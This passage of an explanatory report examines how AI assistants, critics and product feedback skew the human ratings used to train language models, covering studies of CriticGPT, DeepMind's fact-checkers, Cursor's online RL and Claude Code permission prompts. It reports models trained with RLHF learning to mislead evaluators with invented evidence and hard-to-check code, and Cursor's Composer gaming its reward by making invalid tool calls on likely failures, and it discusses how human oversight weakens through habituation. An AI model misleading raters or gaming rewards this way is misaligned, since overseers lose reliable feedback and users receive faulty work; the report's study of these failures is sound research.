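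Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress. If distressing work pushes raters' preferences in one direction, the average shifts by the same amount however many raters there are. This is a hypothesis they have not measured, but their mathematics also applies to endorsements.

They also work out how the shift affects the last stage of RLHF, where a penalty of strength λ keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, a shift of Δr in the reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the original chatbot is equally likely to give either answer in the second row. After training, it would give the worse answer less than 1% of the time with the true scores, but more than 99% of the time with the fitted scores.

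A developer can estimate k by hiding the assistant on a random sample of pairs. Win rates of 62% and 38% are 0.5 and −0.5 in log-odds, and k is the difference between them. For answers of equal quality, about 65 ratings with the assistant and 65 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a k of 1. Detecting a k of 0.2 would take nearly 1,600 of each. The developer could then fit k as a separate term and leave it out when scoring answers, although a single number won't be enough if the assistant sways raters more on some topics than on others.

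### How OpenAI trained its critics

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages of the answer. They trained it mainly on code with known errors:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
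2. The same contractors compared critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or complained about trivial or imaginary ones.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic toward higher scores.
4. For each new answer, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its reward score and its number of comments. By changing the weight on the number of comments, the researchers could trade thoroughness against false alarms.

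The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to check. Without them, a contractor might reward a critique for an obscure claim that merely sounded right. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

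For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each. An earlier rater had noticed all of these errors, so the result can't show how well CriticGPT finds natural errors that people miss.

Some reviewers started with a form that CriticGPT had filled with comments, which they could edit. Their critiques beat those of unaided people 60% of the time. These human-AI teams were more thorough than people alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than unaided people.

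Reviewers in these teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They may have stopped looking for further problems, as the clinicians in Levy's study stopped looking for phrases the system had not marked, or there may have been few problems left to find after CriticGPT's review.

McAleese and colleagues warn that an imaginary bug in a critique could lead a rater to reject good code. They measured how often critiques contained such bugs, but not how often raters believed them.

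OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% similarly poorly.

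The gap between 24% and 6% overstates what the critic added, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted plausible but false complaints, which would count as successes because the measure was whether contractors agreed with the critique.

One experiment did compare raters' choices with the correct answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one without running any code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The critiques came from an early critic, and the researchers had selected problems that were hard for people to judge, though those are the problems for which raters most need help.

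The team did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better chatbot, but noted that it might not, because critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. In the formula, a consistent bias is a k that favours the same kind of answer every time.

### From helping raters to replacing them

Since 2024, AI models have increasingly done the judging themselves. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, AI preference labels have become a default method in published work. Few published training recipes use specialised critics, because the leading general models now judge well enough for most purposes. Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, in which a model writes criteria for each request and a model grades answers against them. In much of mathematics and programming,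 an automatic check of the answer can replace the rater.

People still supply some of the ratings. In the studies Lambert reviews, the best results tend to come from sending difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to AI. The difficult pairs are also the ones where an endorsement could most easily change a person's choice.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier but less biased than AI preference data. When human raters follow an AI assistant, their ratings become more like AI data, though the developer may still label them as human data.

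Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. NVIDIA has disclosed that it combines human preferences from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback, but outsiders can't tell from this what the human raters had on their screens.

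Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The Skywork AI team started with 40 million pairs of answers from public sources and trained its reward models on 26 million of them. A language model first described each request, estimated how controversial it was and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. For a small part of the data, human annotators then checked and edited this material and chose the better answer.

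The annotators could consult search engines, chatbots and specialised models. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model, and they were responsible for the final judgement. The team counts the result as "human annotation".

These labels, which the team calls gold, strongly influence the rest of the process. The team uses them to choose the best version of the reward model and to find the kinds of pairs it gets wrong. The team also gives them to language models as examples for labeling similar pairs, and the reward model trains on the labels those models produce. In the second stage, models go through tens of millions more pairs without human help.

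If annotators adopted an assistant's mistake, that mistake could therefore spread to many machine-made labels. A reward model that learned the mistake would also score better against the gold set, just as each parser in the treebank experiment scored better on the answer key that students made from its output.

The finished reward models show no sign of serious damage from this. The team's best model outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, some of which test objective correctness. But benchmark results can't separate the effect of the assistants from that of the search engines, the detailed rules or the amount of data.

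### Answers that raters find harder to judge

Raters can also reward wrong answers when they have no assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

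| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's judgement was wrong, before / after RLHF | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| People accepted a wrong answer, before / after RLHF | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. Complacency doesn't seem to be the reason, because evaluators earned more for correct judgements and took no less time after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after RLHF.

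After training, the models made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence in the reading task. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people mostly write simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

This differs from the harm assistance can do, because an assistant changes how people rate a given answer, while the models Wen and colleagues trained adapted to weaknesses raters already had. In the formula, an answer's score r includes a bonus for sounding right, and RLHF moves the model toward answers that get more of it. Hiding an assistant would reveal k but leave this bonus in place. Raters would need more time or better ways to check answers, and a good critic might be one such way.

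The two problems can combine. CriticGPT was trained on people's ratings of its critiques, so it too could have learned to sound convincing. The inserted bugs limited this risk because contractors knew of at least one real error that a good critique should mention.

However, the numbers from Wen's experiment may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code for the reading task and found that training cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models saw none of the text, so they could not recognise the right answer, and training could reward little except plausible arguments.

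They repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full texts and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to little better than chance. They did not rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost some text.

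Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so they can't say whether evaluators would have found the corrected model's mistakes easier to spot. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much this happens in a normal training run. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers. The evidence suggests that RLHF can make errors harder to see when the reward model can't check the facts.

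### Ratings that are unstable to begin with

To measure an assistant's effect, a developer has to compare assisted ratings with unassisted ones, which may not be very reliable themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

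They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of such pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 29% of scores for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. One person scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

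The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it remains to be tested whether such filtering produces better reward models.

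Both datasets use numerical scores, whereas most RLHF projects ask people which of two answers is better. That question may be easier to answer consistently, but people don't always stick to their choices. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

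This suggests that many raters would not resist much if an assistant favoured the other answer, although Wu did not test that. It doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong or random, since the swap came afterwards.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Close pairs are also where an endorsement is most likely to change a rater's choice.

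Assistance could even make unstable ratings look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of a genuine preference. But a rater with no preference who follows an assistant that gives the same verdict each time will produce consistent ratings and pass this test. A developer who wants to know what the rater thinks would have to repeat some pairs with the assistant hidden, or use an assistant that gives evidence without a verdict, as Google DeepMind has tried with fact-checkers.

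## Google DeepMind's assisted fact-checkers

An AI assistant can show raters evidence without giving them a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of help with displays that included the AI's verdict. They also tried leaving most items to the AI and asking people only about those where its confidence was low.

### The sentences, the raters and the AI

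The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained people judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team had trained on demonstrations by skilled human fact-checkers. It worked in five steps:

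1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Copy out the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain, claim by claim, whether the evidence supports it.
5. Give a verdict on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which can range from 50% to 100% because there are two possible verdicts.

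The raters came from Prolific and were screened for general competence but not for fact-checking ability. They could search the web. In the first round, 475 of them worked without the AI, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still lower than the AI's score.

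### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues then combined the two sources by routing. If the AI's confidence was above 62%, they accepted its verdict. Otherwise they used the raters' majority. Only 280 sentences, about 15%, went to people. The top row of this table follows from the other two:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters' majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
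| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone (p = 0.012). It worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was uncertain.

The gain amounts to about 30 sentences, small enough for two details of the method to matter. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result may be slightly too high. The reference labels came from trained human raters. If those raters and the Prolific raters tended to misread the same sources, some of the Prolific raters' apparent advantage over the AI would come from shared mistakes. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, but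 they don't give an error rate.

### Evidence helps, verdicts mislead

In the second round, the researchers split the raters into ten groups of about 70 people. One group worked without AI, and the other nine saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotes, explanation, verdict and confidence. One of the nine saw a "debate" between two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. All nine groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

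The table shows how often single raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the explanation and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the display made little difference.

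The researchers reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a rater who was wrong where the AI was wrong had usually given the same answer as the AI. People who never saw the AI's output gave its wrong answer 38.5% of the time. Seeing its explanation and verdict raised this to about 55%, and adding its confidence didn't prevent the increase. People shown the verdict and confidence without an explanation also did significantly worse where the AI was wrong. People shown only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

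Showing search results and selected quotes improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it. Neither search results without the quotes nor the debate made a difference. Raters may have ignored both, particularly the debate, which was very long.

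The evidence that verdicts mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The harm from the explanation and verdict was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of the quotes was the best result of nine comparisons, with a p-value of 0.023. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that good would still be almost one in five. The group with quotes also did not do significantly better than most of the other assisted groups.

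These differences matter more when a developer combines several ratings. If all the sentences within a column of the table are equally hard and raters err independently, a majority of five would be right on about 80% of the 280 sentences without AI, 86% with the quotes, and 75% with the explanation and verdict. As with the shared assistant in the opening example, the explanation and verdict make single raters slightly more accurate but would make the majority less accurate.

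To measure a real majority, the researchers ran the version with search results and quotes again, this time on 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

### Practised raters stopped benefiting

The 91.3% is the paper's headline result, but the comparison with 89.3% isn't a fair test of the quotes. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the later test was open to people who had taken part before. In a final round, Jain and colleagues ran four versions at the same time with the same pool of raters. This table shows the overall accuracy after routing, using majority votes:

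| What raters saw | Earlier rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdict | – | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | – | 88.9% |

When everyone was tested at the same time, the advantage of the quotes shrank from 2 points to 0.2, so much of the earlier gain may have come from practice.

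Unassisted single raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the uncertain ones, up from 67.3% in the second round. The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with the AI's confidence now lowered single raters' accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). A plausible explanation is that practised raters could find good evidence themselves but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

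Paying for accuracy also seemed to make the quotes less helpful. In a separate test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Individual raters in that test scored 72.4% with the quotes and 68.9% without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts.

### Why this isn't a simple story of decline

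The pool of raters got better at the unassisted task even though many of them had used the assistant, which suggests that working with AI does not always erode skill. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including on other teams' fact-checking projects. But they compared averages for the pool rather than following individuals, so weaker raters dropping out may also explain some of the improvement. They also had no group that practised only without AI, and such a group might have improved even more.

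Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that accuracy declined in a similar task. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could have been chance, so Rani and colleagues suspect tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot. This study had no comparison group without AI either.

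The chatbot in that experiment argued for the correct answer, and the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong. People had little reason to doubt it and little practice at reaching a verdict alone. The fact-checkers with an assistant each rated about 20 to 35 sentences per round on average. They had to reach their own verdict on every sentence, and the assistant was often wrong on the hard ones. These differences could explain why one group improved and the other didn't, although nobody has tested this directly.

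An annotation procedure can stop working even if the developer doesn't change it. If a company tests an assistant on new raters, finds that it helps and makes it a permanent part of the rating interface, the same raters might do equally well or better without it a year later. The assistant would also slow them down, since every form of assistance increased the time per sentence.

The company can check by regularly hiding the assistant from a random group of current raters on items with known answers. Detecting a drop like the one from 74.1% to 70.0% would take about 1,900 ratings with the assistant and 1,900 without, and more after allowing for differences between raters and sentences. Comparing this year's assisted raters with last year's unassisted ones would require fewer new ratings but would confuse the effect of the assistant with the effect of practice.

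### Routing works less well on other tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach unusually well because raters can look things up, there is usually a correct answer, and evidence can be separated from a verdict. For a question like which of two replies is kinder, it isn't clear what would count as neutral evidence. CriticGPT's comments on code fall in between, since each one points to a specific passage but also includes a judgment that something is wrong with it.

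Jain has since led two studies of other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions from nine sources, including science exams, long texts and tests of spotting deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions in the main analysis and the human majority on 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Routing had less room to improve accuracy because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it couldn't be used to choose which questions to send to people.

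*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of safety-related questions. People and AI were almost equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, and they often failed on different questions. A router chooses whether to use the human or AI answer to each question, and a perfect one would have reached 78.0%. The routers tested did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two sources throughout.

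Assistance made people's errors more like the AI's. On questions the AI got wrong, the majority vote of three unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time. This fell to 20.6% when raters saw the AI's three most likely answers, even though the researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the AI's confidence to discourage people from just following it. A second method, in which the AI split each question into smaller ones and usually filled in the answers, produced a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. With either method, the overall accuracy of the majority vote changed by only one or two percentage points.

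Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. They didn't test evidence without answers, but recommend it as a starting point for further work. The benefit that Jain and colleagues found has therefore still been shown on only one task, with raters who were new to it.

According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), the small gains discouraged some of Jain's colleagues at DeepMind, and he has left to continue the work at a nonprofit.

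### When a team beats its better member

In most experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

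The result depended heavily on who was better at the task:

| Better alone | Team compared with the better member |
|---|---|
| People | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

Two of the experiments, which had the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time, illustrate this. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

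The DeepMind results fit this pattern. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was more accurate than unassisted raters, and assisted raters didn't beat it. Routing picked out the sentences where people were better, and on those the right kind of help improved their accuracy further, at least at first. With routing, the raters also no longer decided when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

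Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The fact-checking experiment suggests one reason, which is that explanations can greatly raise accuracy in some cases and greatly lower it in others, so the effects offset each other in a single accuracy figure.

Using the AI alone whenever it is better, as the meta-analysis might suggest, makes sense for a single decision. But retraining a model on its own verdicts gives it no new information about its mistakes, and a less accurate human can still supply some. In the data that Shi and colleagues collected, for example, a human majority complemented each of Sonnet and Gemini better than the other model did.

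People can contribute more if they judge separately from the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either alone, because the two made different errors. Asking raters to answer before they see the AI's answer can also keep some of that difference in errors.

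### What a new model would learn from routed labels

Jain and colleagues did not train a new fact-checker on the combined labels, but their figures show where the errors in such a training set would be.

The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those went to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so its wrong verdicts on them would go straight into the training data. Unassisted raters would add about 80 errors of their own, and raters shown the quotes would add only about 43. Better assistance therefore makes the labels more accurate overall, but raises the AI's share of the remaining errors from about 61% to 74%.

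Retraining on these labels would tend to reinforce the mistakes the AI was already confident about. If it also made the AI more confident in general, fewer sentences would fall below the 62% threshold, and people would check less of its work.

A developer could guard against this by also having people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts, about 8% of which would be wrong. But the Prolific raters were less accurate than the AI on these sentences, so their majority would often overrule a correct verdict. The sample would have to go to specialists like those who supplied the reference labels, who should judge each sentence before seeing the AI's verdict.

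## Product feedback: accepted code, approvals and thumbs-up

DeepMind's fact-checkers were employed only to judge each sentence, whereas people who use an AI product are busy with their own work and give the developer feedback as a by-product. A programmer presses a key to accept a line of code, someone working with an agent approves a command so that the agent can continue, and a ChatGPT user clicks a thumbs-up. Companies can collect millions of these reactions a day without paying anyone.

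A developer who trains a model on product feedback has to make assumptions about the user. If the developer counts an accepted suggestion as good, they assume that the programmer read it. If they count an approved action as safe, they assume that the user checked it, and if they count a thumbs-up as a sign of quality, they assume that the user could tell a good answer from a pleasant one.

### Training on the Tab key

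Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions to its suggestions.

In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

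The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects reactions and updates the model. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the gain in acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Leaving these out spares programmers some distraction, but the higher rate doesn't show that the code they accepted was any better.

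The 25% rule works differently when people accept code without reading it. Suppose that users accept 90% of correct suggestions and a share *d* of wrong ones. A suggestion with a chance *q* of being correct then has a 0.9*q* + *d*(1 − *q*) chance of acceptance. Setting this equal to 0.25 gives the lowest *q* at which a suggestion is worth showing:

| Wrong suggestions that users accept | Chance of being correct at which showing starts to pay |
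|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 7% |
| More than 25% | 0% |

In the last row, the model earns a reward even for suggestions that are certain to be wrong. Users might notice the extra mistakes and start reading the suggestions again, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent more time on applications when they had the weaker AI. How far the model drifts would depend on how soon users noticed.

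Habit seems to affect acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions tended to be more likely to accept new ones. Those developers may be less careful, or they may do work that the model handles well.

The definition of a rejection matters too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open re-creation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Spending eleven seconds reading a good suggestion therefore counts as rejecting it, even though accepting it unread would count in its favour.

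### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post gives no margins of error or baseline rates.

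Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Agents act by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

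Jackson and his co-authors argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a real product, because users trying to get something done are unforgiving and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is good when users notice the failure. But if a user accepts code with a subtle fault and never looks at it again, the model still gets a good reward and nobody reports the fault.

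### What people approve

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user before taking an action such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how closely users were paying attention, since most commands are harmless and a careful user might approve just as many. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

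In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. If a developer had used their decisions as safety labels, 86% of the labels on these dangerous commands would have been wrong.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the complacency in the cockpit experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through many requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

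Anthropic published these results to support auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the actions it allows no longer come with a human approval to train on, so the developer has to learn from what users do afterwards.

### Checking less, or checking differently

Experienced users may approve more because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

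The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some increase would be likely even without closer supervision, because users who have turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead.

Users interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already had enough help. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The approval and interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day.

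Anthropic's two reports can both be true, since people could approve requests without thinking and still watch the overall result. To find out whether interrupting works as well as careful approval, researchers would have to count the errors each kind of user catches.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects, across 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between their early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is unlikely. The rise for agent code also remained after an adjustment for calendar time, so improvements in the agents can't easily explain all of it.

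The study attributes the pattern mainly to habituation under a growing workload. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the study interprets as time in the queue. But it did not measure whether the later approvals let through more faults. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was better, for example if they had learned which tasks to give an agent.

Records from code editors show that people who use AI still revise a great deal. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 developers who adopted an AI assistant with 400 who never used that assistant, from October 2022 to October 2024. Deletions grew by about 102 a month among the adopters and by 7.6 among the others. The adopters' typing also grew faster, by 587 characters a month compared with 75. The adopters started debugging about as often as before, while the others did so slightly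 less often.

These developers had chosen whether to use the assistant, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. More deletion could mean more careful correction or more bad code to correct. In a separate survey of 62 AI users, half reported no change in how often they edited their code, so asking people about their habits may not reveal much.

### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

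The best-known study of AI and critical thinking at work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. Respondents described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. The study's main limitation is that it relies on self-reports.

People rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69). Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the statistical model included confidence in the AI on the particular task.

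Their explanations show how a developer can mistake acceptance of unchecked work for approval. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to work faster and had little time to think about the result. A marketing writer left the checking to colleagues. Others didn't know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. All of them might have accepted the output, and a product that recorded only acceptance would record the same thing for them as for someone who had verified every line.

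The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that anyone's thinking declined. People may sensibly check less where the AI is reliable. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have judged it carefully and decided it needed no changes.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

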